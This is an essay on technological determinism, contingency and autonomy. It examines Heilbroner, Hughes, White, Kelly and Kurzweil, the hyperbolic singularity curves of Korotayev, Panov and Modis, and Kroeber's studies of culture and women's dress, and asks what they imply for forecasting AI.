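# Contingency and determinism in the development of technology, and what they imply for forecasting AI

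## What determinism, autonomy and contingency mean

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops in a largely fixed sequence, that it determines the shape of society, or both. Opponents hold that technology's course depends on human choices and accidents and could have been different. The dispute dates back at least to 1847, when Karl Marx wrote that the hand-mill gives you the feudal lord and the steam-mill the industrial capitalist. It matters for forecasting because any prediction of what machines will do in ten years rests on an assumption, usually unstated, about whether people might decide to build different machines or none. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) opens with Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen's remark that technology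 may not drive history, but influential people believe that it does, and their belief has real consequences.

Philosophers sometimes call the opposite of determinism voluntarism. *Dramatic Tensions*, a passage in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Technology*, describes voluntarists as people who think technical development is completely malleable, and determinists as people who think it follows an inner logic that humans do little more than carry out. The determinists' analogy in the passage is a perpetual motion machine, which nobody can build however much they want one. The analogy doesn't establish determinism, because physics rules out some machines but doesn't determine which of the others people will make.

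Determinism is out of favour among historians. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, reports that those who have studied the origins of technologies closely generally regard them as social products that democracies can control. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* says historians and sociologists now find talk of inevitability laughable, and that in technological change "nothing is historically necessary". Many inventors and technology writers believe the opposite, and they also have evidence for their view.

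### Three questions that need separate answers

The word "determinism" can refer to the claim that technology follows a fixed course, that it determines what society looks like, or that people can predict where it is going. People often argue as if one of these claims implied the other two.

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *Subversive Rationalization*, breaks determinism into two premises. Unilinear progress is the idea that technology develops along a single path from less to more advanced. Determination by the base is the idea that social institutions must adapt to the technology that results. Either can be true without the other. Even if the petrol car beat its steam and electric rivals by luck, it would still have reshaped American cities. And if the car was bound to come, a country could still have taxed it heavily and kept its trams.

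Whether technology's course can be predicted is also a separate question from whether it is fixed. A railway timetable is entirely a matter of human choice, yet passengers can use it to predict trains well enough. Technology might also have a fixed next step that nobody can name until somebody has taken it. The success or failure of forecasts therefore does not prove whether the course was fixed or open.

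### Two senses of "autonomous"

"Autonomous" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that culture and technology follow dynamics that nobody could derive from biology or physics (autonomy from nature), or that technology develops regardless of what particular people decide (autonomy from choice).

Evidence that culture is more than biology does not settle whether anyone can steer it. Someone who thinks that genes do not determine whether a people builds cathedrals or container ports may conclude that people control their culture. They may also conclude, as the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber did, that culture is independent of individuals as well as genes. Someone else might deny that culture was ever separate from nature, and regard technology as a continuation of evolution or thermodynamics with new materials. On that view, we cannot choose the course of technology because nature governs it.

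Technology could be autonomous from choice even though its history consists of people deciding things. One version of this claim is that inventors are replaceable. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants*, argues that once the supporting technology exists the next step follows, and that if one inventor does not take it another will. Another version, central for the political scientist Allan Dafoe, is that competition pushes states and firms to adopt useful technologies, because those that decline lose ground to those that adopt.

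Neither version specifies whether "regardless of what people decide" refers to one inventor, one company, one state or everybody at once, and the claim gets much harder to defend as the group grows. If Alexander Graham Bell had never lived, Elisha Gray would have introduced a telephone, so Bell's decision made little difference to whether telephones exist. That does not show that a government, or all governments acting together, could have made no difference.

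### Contingency and the replayed tape

An outcome is contingent if small changes earlier on would have produced a different one. The usual illustration is a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's book *Wonderful Life* (1989). Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some point in the past, erasing everything that happened afterwards, and letting the tape run again to see whether the result looked like the original. He wrote that any replay would send evolution down "a pathway radically different from the road actually taken".

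His wording covers two experiments. If you rewind and replay without changing anything, you learn whether chance is at work, because the same start may lead to different ends. If you first alter some early event "ever so slightly", you learn how sensitive the process is. A process with no chance in it can still be very sensitive. In a weather model, for example, a tiny change in the starting figures grows into a different storm. Historians mostly ask what would have happened if an event had been different, such as if Edison had died in childhood, and contingency here means sensitivity to such changes. Its degree depends on how small the change was, how long ago it happened and how different the outcome is. An economist might ask how many stable paths there are. If there is only one, an economy pushed off it gradually returns, so accidents have no lasting effect.

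In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy applies Gould's experiment to technology. He imagines history diverging from ours shortly after *Homo sapiens* evolved and running forward to 2022, and asks whether the people there would have the wheel, steam engines, railways, computers and social media, or machines working on principles alien to us. Nobody can run this experiment, as Kelly concedes in *Progression of the Inevitable*. He writes that a believer in inevitability would have to show that the same "abstracted" inventions would arise again in roughly the same order, however one disturbed history. The strength of that claim depends heavily on how loosely one reads "abstracted" and "roughly".

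### Five levels of description: the electric lamp

A claim that a technology was inevitable is incomplete unless it specifies which aspect was inevitable. There are at least five aspects to distinguish: whether the technology appears at all, when it appears, in what order relative to other technologies, what form it takes, and how people use it. For the incandescent electric lamp, the answer is different for nearly every aspect.

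The case for inevitability is strong if the question is only whether a technology will ever exist. Kelly cites a history of Edison's lamp by Robert Friedel, Paul Israel and Bernard Finn that lists 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Even without Edison, or any one of the others, it is very hard to imagine that a world with electricity and glass would never have had an incandescent bulb. But this is a weak sense of "inevitable". Kelly himself calls it trivial on his website, The Technium, because some tinkerer will eventually build almost anything that can be built, including jetpacks and glow-in-the-dark cats.

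*Date.* Humphry Davy made a metal strip glow with a battery at the start of the nineteenth century, but practical lamps came only around 1879, when Joseph Swan in England and Edison in America both had carbon filaments working. A hot filament soon burns up without a good vacuum, which inventors lacked until Hermann Sprengel's mercury pump of 1865, so the lamp could hardly have come much earlier. It would hardly have come much later without Edison, because Swan had one too. But if nobody had worked on vacuum pumps, it might have come decades later.

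The order in which technologies appear is partly necessary and partly contingent. The electric lamp had to come after the battery and the vacuum pump because it depended on both. It also came after the telephone, which Bell patented in 1876, but neither device needed the other, so their order could easily have been reversed.

*Form.* The 23 early bulbs differed in filament shape, wire material, current strength and base design. Kelly takes this as proof that form is open, and says that a coil of tungsten in an oval vacuum bulb was not inevitable. But some features of form are far more open than others. Makers who kept looking had a good reason to end up with tungsten, because it has the highest melting point of any metal and a hotter filament gives more light for the same power. The base is a better example of an open feature. British lamps have long used a bayonet cap and American lamps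 Edison's screw, and there is no physical reason to prefer either.

Local decisions matter most in the *use* of a technology. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview, the historian Thomas Hughes says he found that apprehensive small-town councils in Victorian England stopped electrification for many years. Working electric lamps existed, but whether a family had one to read by depended on its town.

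Kelly takes a rule of thumb for this pattern from the inventor Danny Hillis. Of perhaps ten thousand people who conceive of a possible invention, a thousand imagine how it might work, a hundred think through the details, ten get a device running, and one gets the world to adopt it. Nobody has counted these people. The numbers illustrate the idea that an invention becomes less inevitable, and more open to human will, as it becomes more specific.

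That is plausible, but it depends on how precisely the invention is described. Almost any history will contain an invention described as loosely as "light from electricity", while no two histories will contain the same invention if the description is exact enough. An author who chooses the level of detail after seeing the evidence can therefore make an invention look either inevitable or contingent. This probably explains some of the disagreement between Kelly and the historians, since he looks at whether a technology exists and they study its form and use. Both describe what they see accurately.

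People still disagree about how far the large families of technology were bound to appear, and how soon. Clancy takes a middle position. He thinks early accidents have lasting effects, because the space of possible combinations is huge, inventors search it haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it. But he also notes that only a small part of the space may be useful, and that inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. He concludes that policy can probably do much to change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, while the major paradigms will tend to appear eventually. He offers this as a considered suspicion, which seems about right for the evidence he has.

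### Heilbroner's case for a fixed sequence

*Do Machines Make History?*, a 1967 essay by the economist Robert Heilbroner, is the classic modern argument about the order in which technologies develop. Heilbroner divides Marx's remark into two questions, first why technology evolves in the sequence it does, and then how a technology affects the society that has it.

He claims outright that technologies develop in a fixed order. In his view, the steam-mill follows the hand-mill because it is the next stage in a conquest of nature that has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". A society cannot reach the hydroelectric plant before it has mastered the steam-mill, or nuclear power before it has gone through the age of electricity. He offers three pieces of evidence for this order.

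His first piece of evidence is simultaneous invention. If several people find the same thing at about the same time, discovery seems to move along a frontier of knowledge rather than "in grab-bag fashion". He adds that inventions arrive in clusters, and quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Gilfillan's count suggests that flight was coming, but it also supports the other side, because it shows how many ways there were to do it.

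He then points to the absence of leaps. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to draw power from the atom in 1700, and most advances look incremental, at least in retrospect. This is true, but it supports him only a little, because a process that moves in small steps can still have many possible outcomes. Living things also evolve from what already exists, and Gould still expected a different result from every replay of evolution.

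Heilbroner's last piece of evidence is predictability. He ventures that many scientists would be willing to predict the general nature of technology 25 or even 50 years ahead. Their willingness is little evidence without a record of success, and he admits that some past predictions were ludicrous.

Heilbroner calls his argument a prima facie case, says he knows of no empirical studies of the question, and warns against assuming that earlier developments caused later ones. He then adds two constraints that he considers more fundamental. A society can build only what its stock of knowledge allows, and it also needs the material competence. Hero of Alexandria could make a steam toy, but a useful steam engine required large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder. Many industries must also be able to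 change together, which requires specialisation and therefore accumulated capital.

These constraints are the best part of the essay, and they explain why the lamp came only after the pump. They show that steps have prerequisites, but the fact that B requires A does not mean that B must follow A, or that only B could. The constraints also do not bind every society equally. Countries that built mobile-phone networks without laying many landlines skipped a stage that the pioneers had gone through, because they could buy what the pioneers had learned.

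Heilbroner himself limits his sequence to the technology of production, and to societies that care to develop it. Rewards and incentives help determine whether a society puts its effort into war, the arts, farming or industry. His example is interchangeable parts, which appeared first in France and then independently in England, but took root in neither for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in America, where the government backed them, labour was expensive and no guild tradition stood in the way. In the terms used for the lamp, he holds that order is roughly fixed but use is open.

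He answers the question about society with William James's phrase "soft determinism". He argues that machinery determines much of what skills a workforce needs and how managers supervise it, but not a society's politics, since the Soviet Union called itself socialist while using much the same technology as capitalist countries. He wrote that a society built on computers would surely bring technicians and bureaucrats, but he could not say whether it would bring capitalists or commissars.

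Heilbroner thought that technology feels like an outside force only in a particular historical period, when markets spread inventions automatically and public means of controlling them are still rudimentary. If so, technology's autonomy from human choice is a product of institutions, and other institutions could end it. In 1967 he believed that markets were already becoming less free. The deregulation of the 1980s went the other way, which suggests that institutions are harder to forecast than machines.

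### Bimber's three meanings and Hughes's momentum

In Smith's collection, the political scientist Bruce Bimber found that writers use "technological determinism" in three senses. In the normative sense, technology develops on its own because a society judges everything by efficiency and productivity and no longer considers other ends. In the nomological sense (from the Greek for "law"), the laws of nature and the present state of affairs leave only one possible future for technology, whatever anyone wants. In the unintended-consequences sense, inventions have effects that nobody foresaw or can control. Bimber thinks only the nomological claim should be called technological determinism, because the normative claim puts the cause in attitudes that people can change, and legislation and wars have unforeseen effects just as machines do. By this standard few writers are determinists, and Heilbroner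 is at most partly one. *Is Technology an Autonomous Process?* is more conciliatory and tries to keep part of both the nomological and normative claims, arguing that technology does push into every field of life but that people can counteract it.

Hughes, the historian of the town councils, thought the answer depended on a system's age. His book *Networks of Power* (1983) follows the growth of electric power as a system, and *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) sums up his view that the course of such systems results from social pulls and constraints together with what the science and the materials allow. A young system is fairly easy to shape. As it grows, it gathers invested money, trained staff and organisations with a stake in its future, and society then does more of the adapting. Hughes called this technological momentum. Feenberg, in *Momentum*, presents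 the idea to readers who no longer see technology as fate but recognise that people are not free to make whatever they please. Momentum explains why large systems persist, but explains little about why anyone invented the lamp. Hughes did not think momentum was irresistible, and he considered technology "quite tamable". But his town councils were dealing with a young industry, and a council that tried to keep electricity out fifty years later would have had a much harder time.

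## Theories that treat technology as a continuation of nature

Hughes traced the momentum of large systems to investments, careers and organisations, all of them human arrangements. Some writers look for a deeper cause, arguing that technology continues a process that began before there were people, such as the capture of energy or the evolution of life. If they are right, human decisions may matter less than they seem to, because those decisions are part of a natural process that already has a direction. The best-known theories of this kind come from the anthropologist Leslie White, the geologist Peter Haff, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Kelly.

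### White's law of energy

White set out his law in a 1943 article, *Energy and the Evolution of Culture*. He claimed that culture advances when people harness more energy per head each year, or when their tools use that energy more efficiently. In *The Science of Culture* (1949) he wrote this as E × T → C, where E is energy per person per year, T is the efficiency of the tools and C is the level of cultural development.

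White's reasoning starts from thermodynamics. Living things must keep taking in energy to stay alive, and he regarded culture as the human way of getting it. A forager has little more than the power of the human body, about 100 watts. Farming added crops and draught animals, coal and oil added far more, and the average American now uses nearly a hundred times as much energy as the body alone. White expected history to move in jumps, one for each new source of energy, and he thought nuclear power might bring the next. He also knew that a jump could take a long time to arrive, and he blamed the slow progress between the first agricultural civilisations and the steam engine on the institutions that farming had created.

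The law is hard to test because only E has an agreed unit. Energy use per head in the United States peaked in the 1970s, but few people think American technology stopped advancing then. White could have replied that T rose enough to compensate, and perhaps it did, but he gave no way to measure T for a whole culture. His law is more convincing as a constraint, since a society that runs on muscle power cannot smelt aluminium in bulk.

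### Haff's technosphere

In 2014 Haff, who worked at Duke University, published a theory of the "technosphere", the worldwide system of power stations, roads, ships, banks and bureaucracies, and the people who operate them. He treats it as a geological layer comparable to the atmosphere or the biosphere. The technosphere consumes energy, mostly from fossil fuels, and the arrangements that keep the energy flowing tend to persist.

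In *Humans and Technology in the Anthropocene*, Haff lists six rules for how people relate to the technosphere. Most people cannot significantly influence a large technological system, and most must do some work that keeps it running. The system must provide conditions in which most people can survive and function, or it would lose its workforce. He therefore expects the technosphere to resist any serious cut in its energy supply, and to support people about as well as its own operation requires.

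This describes an individual's situation quite well, since someone who gives up electricity makes no difference to the grid. But people could be parts of the system and still control it, as a thermostat controls the heating system of which it is a small part. Haff argues that a person cannot control a system with a wider range of behaviours than their own, but regulators rarely need to control every behaviour. To reduce lead in the air, for example, a government only has to control what refiners put in petrol.

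### Kelly's technium and Kurzweil's accelerating returns

In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly calls the whole of technology, including software, laws and institutions, the "technium", and describes it as the seventh kingdom of life. He argues that inventions recombine and compete much as organisms do, and that physics limits which forms work. He therefore expects the technium to keep becoming more complex, diverse and specialised, as life did, but he doesn't forecast particular machines or dates. Much of his evidence comes from inventions that different people made independently. Kelly also leaves room for human choice. He thinks it shapes technology alongside physical necessity and historical accident, taking the place that natural selection has in the evolution of living things.

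Kurzweil is much more specific, dividing the history of the universe into six epochs that, as Big Think notes, begin with physics. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that each stage of evolution produces tools that make the next stage faster. DNA made it possible to store the results of evolution, brains learned faster than genes could change, and computers now help engineers design better computers. Each technology slows down as it approaches its limits, but another takes over. A speaker in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002) described the resulting curve, which looks like a smooth exponential, as a "cascade of S-curves". Kurzweil expects the process to lead to a Singularity around 2045, when machine intelligence will have changed human life beyond recognition. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) fairly characterises this as a claim that the Singularity is inevitable, not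 just likely.

Kurzweil estimated that all the progress of the twentieth century would have taken only twenty years at the rate of the year 2000. By his estimate, the same amount of progress would next take fourteen years, and then seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, reads these figures as ever-shorter doublings and objects that they soon become absurd. If each doubling took half as long as the last, they would take 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … = 28 years altogether, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But the figures also roughly fit a rate of progress that doubles every ten years, which would remain finite on every date. At that pace, the first twenty years' worth of progress takes between 12 and 13 years, the second takes about 7, and the whole twenty-first century brings about 15,000 years' worth, compared with Kurzweil's own figure of 20,000.

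An evolutionary view of technology also does not require belief in a Singularity. In *Thinkism*, Kelly tells readers not to expect one in their lifetimes. He defines "thinkism" as the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, and argues that many problems also require experiments, which take time however intelligent the experimenter is.

### One curve from the Milky Way to the internet

Kurzweil's most ambitious evidence is a chart of milestones from the formation of the galaxy to the present, with the gaps between them getting steadily shorter. Charts like this are popular in "big history", which studies everything since the Big Bang as a single story. Researchers turn each gap into a rate by dividing one by its length in years, so a gap of a hundred years gives a rate of one-hundredth of a milestone per year.

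Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, showed that the curve behind Kurzweil's chart is not an exponential. It closely follows a hyperbola:

rate = C / (t* − t)

Here t is the date, C is a constant and t* is a fixed date in the future. Korotayev obtained values of about 2 for C and 2029 for t*. In 1829 there were 200 years to go, so the rate was 2/200, or one milestone per century. In AD 29 it was one per thousand years. In 2019 it would have been one every five years, and on the day before t* it would be two a day. At t* the denominator is zero and the rate has no finite value, so mathematicians call that point a singularity. An exponential doubles at fixed intervals, whereas this rate doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so it doubles infinitely many times before t*.

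The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had already written the same pattern as a sequence of dates, tₙ = t* − T/αⁿ, where T is the length of the whole history, α is the factor by which each phase is shorter than the one before, and t* is the date on which the sequence converges. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (2005), he used a list that runs from the origin of life to the information revolution, and found that α was about 2.67 and t* was 2004, give or take 15 years. When Korotayev fitted the hyperbola to essentially the same list, he got 2027. His figure of 2029 came from a different list, by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, which Kurzweil had used for one of his charts. Modis fits another kind of curve to his milestones, which has no t* and puts the fastest change at about 1990.

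In *Mega-History and the 21st century singularity puzzle*, Nazaretyan takes the extrapolation seriously and expects a decisive turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev thinks the formula describes four billion years of real acceleration, but he does not take the extrapolation seriously. He thinks t* marks roughly where the acceleration gives way to a long slowdown.

### Who chose the milestones

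The dates depend on which events are listed, and nobody has a rule for choosing them. Panov says that there is no exact method for selecting his "biospheric revolutions" and offers them as a proposal for discussion. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) explains that he collected events from thirteen sources, grouped them into 28 "canonical" milestones, and assumed that all 28 were about equally important. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis himself was one of the thirteen sources.

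The apparent rate of change depends heavily on how events are grouped into milestones. A single milestone on Modis's list, which he dates to 430 million years ago, covers the Cambrian explosion, the first vertebrates, the arrival of plants on land, and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. These events span more than 200 million years. Another milestone contains only the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. A palaeontologist could easily split the older entry into seven, which would make the rate of change in that period look several times higher. Eight of the 27 milestones that Korotayev used fall within the last five thousand years. This may be because change has accelerated, but people also know more about recent events and care more about them.

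Korotayev had similar doubts about the milestones and their dates, but he changed his mind because the curves fitted to Panov's and Modis's lists were almost identical. C is 2.1 for one and 1.9 for the other, and both have an R² of about 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Panov and Modis worked independently and shared no sources, and most of Panov's sources were Russian. Their lists also have little in common between the Cambrian explosion and the appearance of modern humans.

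The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the method produces this result from almost any list in which the gaps between events shrink roughly in proportion to their age. If each event is between a third and a half as old as the one before, counting back from t*, the gap to the next event is between a half and two-thirds of the event's age. The rate is then always a number between 1.5 and 2, divided by the age, which matches the formula whatever the events are. The ages also range from ten billion years to a few decades, and on a scale that wide even a threefold error hardly shows. Anyone who divides history into shorter periods as the records improve, as most textbooks do, will end up with roughly this spacing. If two lists name different events and still give the same curve, a shared habit of spacing explains it at least as well as a law of nature does.

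t* is even less certain. An event two million years ago is practically the same distance from 2029 as from 2400, so only the last few milestones can determine the date. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, found much the same with his own type of curve: milestones before the Renaissance had very little effect.

The estimate of t* depends heavily on which milestones are used and how they are dated. If successive gaps shrink by a constant ratio, three milestones are enough to fix t*. Modis's last four date from about 1775, 1900, 1950 and 1995. The first three give a t* of 1983, which had already passed when he published the list. The last three give 2400, because the gaps between them, 50 and 45 years, are hardly shrinking. The 1950 milestone is another cluster, which runs from the Second World War to Sputnik. If Modis had dated it to 1957, the year of Sputnik,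 the last three would have given 2071. Fitting the whole list smooths out these jumps but adds no information about the date.

Panov also extended his curve back in time. If the phases get longer as one goes back, the chemical evolution that preceded life should have taken between five and seven billion years. The Earth is about 4.6 billion years old and life on it about four billion, so there was not enough time for it here. Panov suggested that the chemistry had developed on planets around older stars and spread through the galaxy, though many people would conclude that the curve does not apply to the origin of life. He presented his suggestion as a hypothesis and warned that his formula was descriptive and could not support serious predictions about the far future.

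### The same curve for population

World population is a much better test, because demographers estimate it without having to decide which events were important. In 1960 *Doomsday*, an article in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, reported that population from AD 1 to 1958 had followed the same hyperbola, with the number of people in place of a rate. Its t* was 13 November 2026. Korotayev found that the formula fits the estimates from 1000 to 1970 with an R² of 0.996.

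This curve also has a plausible mechanism. More people means more potential inventors, and better technology feeds more people, so growth speeds up as population rises. The pattern held for centuries, but from the early 1970s population fell further and further below the curve as birth rates declined in one country after another. In 2026 the world's population is about 8.3 billion and is growing by less than 1 per cent a year.

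This is probably the best result that the hyperbolic tradition has produced. The pattern was real and lasted a very long time, and someone who relied on it in 1960 would have been right for about another decade. But the formula left out contraception, girls' schooling and how many children couples wanted, so it could not be used to predict when or why the pattern would break.

### Modis's case against a singularity

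Modis supplied the milestones for Kurzweil's chart and became one of the main critics of what Kurzweil did with them. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth does not stay exponential. It follows an S-curve, which has the formula

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness (it is unrelated to Panov's α). Growth is proportional both to how much has already happened and to how much room is left. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly at first because there is plenty of grass, and then slow down as it runs out. Early on, an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. By the time it has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, the two differ by about 15 per cent of what the S-curve has reached. Modis looked at cases such as American oil production and world population, and concluded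 that a growing quantity begins to have serious effects on society at between 7 and 13 per cent of its ceiling. It can then grow at most about fourteenfold, which he thinks is too little for a singularity.

Modis also pointed out that an exponential curve fitted to his milestones would put more of them in 2025 alone than in the whole twentieth century. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he noted that the exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His S-curve put the next one at around 2033.

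This test is less clean than it looks because the person who drew up the list also judges whether anything new belongs on it. Someone who counted the smartphone or deep learning as a milestone would reach a different verdict. By Modis's own count, the S-curve was also wrong about timing. It put the next milestone in 2033, but by 2025 he was already counting AI as the latest one, comparable in importance to the internet. He now expects the next in about 2050 to 2052.

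The ceiling of an S-curve is hard to estimate from its early part, and standard methods tend to set it too low. Modis forecast that internet use would level off at 72 per cent of Americans and, in the world outside the United States and the European Union, at 33 per cent within ten years, though he accepted that it would eventually rise much further in Africa, China and India. By the early 2020s more than nine in ten Americans were online, and so were about two-thirds of all people. He was surely right that growth cannot remain exponential for ever, but a forecaster needs to know when it will stop. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth* points out that his milestones fit both the first half of an S-curve and the approach to a singularity.

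### Two papers from 2025

Some recent versions of the idea that technology continues nature are built around machine learning. *The Universe Learning Itself* (Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues, 2025) retells the history of the universe in the language of dynamical systems. Its central concept is the attractor, a state or set of states that a system tends towards from many starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from wherever you release it. The paper describes galaxies, climates, species and habits of thought in these terms. Training a neural network also fits, since it repeatedly adjusts the network's settings to reduce its errors, until they settle at values where the errors are low.

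Singh and colleagues suggest that there may be a broad class of systems that learn models of their surroundings and use them to plan, and that evolution may reach this class by many routes. But they call the particular path that led to AI on Earth "contingent in exquisite detail". It depended on one line of primates, the industrial revolution, particular training methods and economies that rewarded large-scale computing. In the terms used earlier for the electric lamp, existence may be close to fixed while order, date and form are open.

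The paper does not show that AI is an attractor even in this broad sense, and it leaves open whether such systems are typical among all possible histories of the universe. An attractor in the strict sense requires equations and a set of starting points that lead to it. Physicists have these for some models of the early universe. For human societies, the paper offers equations of a general form with no measured values, and it disclaims any ability to predict across all these scales. It also points out that engineers choose a neural network's structure and the measure of error it minimises, which weakens the analogy with galaxies, since nobody chose the laws they follow.

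Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, by contrast, compares present-day machine learning with the Modern Synthesis, the combination of natural selection and genetics that dominated twentieth-century biology. Later biologists found that it explained too little about how organisms develop, so they supplemented it with evolutionary developmental biology. Erden thinks AI needs a similar extension because neural networks tend to lose what they know when they train on something new, and because their inner workings are too tangled for engineers to understand or modify piece by piece. He expects that systems without these limits would make an AI-driven singularity realistic.

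Whether or not Erden is right about the limits, he draws on evolution to recommend what researchers should build, and his singularity depends on someone following that advice. Kurzweil's law, by contrast, is supposed to operate through whatever inventors happen to do. Both men invoke evolution and a singularity, but they disagree about how much depends on human choice.

### Physical limits and human decisions

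Physics is most useful here for ruling things out, such as perpetual motion machines. Similarly, no society can for long use more energy than it can obtain. Evolutionary theories can support weaker claims about tendencies. For example, inventors build on existing parts, so a world with more parts will probably produce more complicated machines. This tendency would probably hold in many alternative histories.

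Forecasters usually need to know something more specific, such as whether a particular country will have a particular technology by a particular year. White's law yields the same prediction for any two countries with the same energy use and efficiency, even if one uses coal and the other uranium. France generates about two-thirds of its electricity in nuclear reactors, while Germany, a neighbour with similar wealth and the same scientific knowledge, shut down its last three reactors in April 2023.

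## Arguments that culture follows its own course and cannot be predicted

French and German engineers worked with the same physics, so the difference between the two countries' power stations came from politics and public opinion. Many anthropologists hold that culture follows its own course. One of them, Kroeber, thought that culture changed in an orderly way and tried to measure that order in women's dresses. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre, however, thought that much of the future could not be predicted because it depends on ideas that nobody has had yet.

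### Kroeber's superorganic

*The Superorganic* (Kroeber, 1917) compared how birds and people came to fly. The ancestors of birds gave up a pair of grasping limbs for wings, whereas people built aeroplanes and kept their hands. Similarly, a mammal species that moves to the Arctic evolves heavy fur, but people who moved there built closed houses, and their babies are still born naked. Civilisation can change without any change in human bodies, so Kroeber concluded that heredity could not explain its history. He gave the example of Athens, whose achievements changed enormously between 550 and 450 BC, although the heredity of its people could hardly have changed. Kroeber was arguing against eugenicists and race theorists, who had many eminent supporters at the time.

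Kroeber had a strong case for culture's autonomy from nature. Genes change far too slowly to explain why computers shrank from the size of a room to the size of a pocket in fifty years. Biology still influences culture, since doorways everywhere suit human height, but it cannot explain most differences between one century and another.

Kroeber then argued that culture is also independent of individuals. He thought that genius could not explain why one age achieves more than another, because large groups contain roughly the same mix of talent. In his view, what gifted people discover depends on the civilisation they are born into. If Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both died before publishing the theory of natural selection, Kroeber was sure that others would soon have produced it. He also cited Gregor Mendel, whose work on heredity went almost unnoticed from 1865 until 1900,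 when three botanists independently rediscovered it within a few weeks. Kroeber argued that biologists had not been ready for it, and that genetics was discovered in 1900 "because it could have been discovered only then". White, who proposed the energy law, later took a similar view of individuals, though he thought culture had a physical cause.

This second argument is much weaker. Differences in talent may average out over a large population, but the effects of one person's actions may not, because other people copy them. Kroeber also had no way to tell whether a society was ready for an idea except by whether it accepted the idea. If it rejected the idea, he could say the discoverer was early, so no case could count against him. His argument also allowed for long delays. He thought the followers of Darwin and Wallace would have done their work "immediately, as history reckons time", which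 could mean several years later, and Mendel's work took 35 years to be accepted.

Two anthropologists objected in the same journal that year. Edward Sapir (1917), in *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?*, agreed with Kroeber about biology but thought it took almost religious faith to deny individuals any influence on culture. He pointed out that Kroeber had taken his examples from inventions and scientific theories, and asked readers to consider Jesus, Muhammad, Shakespeare and Beethoven instead. Nobody else would have written the *Eroica*, even though someone else would have published natural selection. According to Savage Minds' *Responses to the superorganic* (2013), Alexander Goldenweiser replied that innovators inevitably put something particular to themselves into what they add. He suspected that anthropologists saw no individual influence in small societies because they had so few detailed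 accounts of people's lives there.

### Kroeber's measurements of dresses

Kroeber tested his idea on fashion, where people expect whim and personality to matter most. For a study published in 1919, he measured eight features of women's evening dress, including skirt length and width, in illustrations from fashion journals, usually ten for each year from 1844 to 1919. He expressed the measurements as percentages of the figure's height so that he could compare pictures of different sizes. Skirt width appeared to follow a cycle of 100 to 120 years, and skirt length a cycle of about 35 years. Kroeber thought these movements were far larger than anything a single designer could have caused.

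The data could not support cycles that long, because a 75-year series does not contain one full hundred-year cycle. For the period before 1844, Kroeber relied on a general impression of how wide skirts had been. The width of shoulder exposure had moved in one direction for seventy years, so he doubled that period and suggested a cycle of about a century and a half. In *The Prediction of Cultural Change* (1931), the psychologists Floyd Allport and Dale Hartman noted that some of his yearly averages came from only four or five pictures, and that he had given no measure of their reliability.

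Kroeber made predictions that people could check. He wrote that a girl who wore braids in 1919 would wear longer dresses than her mother's by the time she had daughters, and that her skirts would get wider each decade until she was a grandmother. The first prediction was largely right, because floor-length evening dresses returned in the 1930s. The second was less accurate. Skirts were very full in the 1950s, but the fashionable dresses of the 1920s were straight, and so were many of those of the mid-1960s. Kroeber also wrote that the pattern would break altogether if women exchanged skirts for trousers.

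In *Three centuries of women's dress fashions*, Jane Richardson and Kroeber (1940) extended the measurements to 1605–1936, with figures for nearly every year from 1787. They measured the length and width of the skirt, the position and width of the waist, and the depth and width of the neckline. Most of these dimensions took about fifty years to move from one extreme to the other, so a full cycle lasted about a century. The variation among dresses from the same year was greatest around the French Revolution and the Napoleonic Wars, and again from the First World War onwards. Richardson and Kroeber suggested that Western dress had a basic pattern, with a long full skirt and a narrow waist, and that political upheaval unsettled it.

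This was a much better study, but three centuries contain only about three cycles of that length, and the continuous figures cover only one and a half cycles. A quantity that varies at random within limits can also look cyclical. Skirts cannot go below the floor, and a waist cannot be narrower than the body, so any long drift must eventually turn back. The economist Eugen Slutsky had shown in 1927 that adding up random shocks produces waves that closely resemble business cycles.

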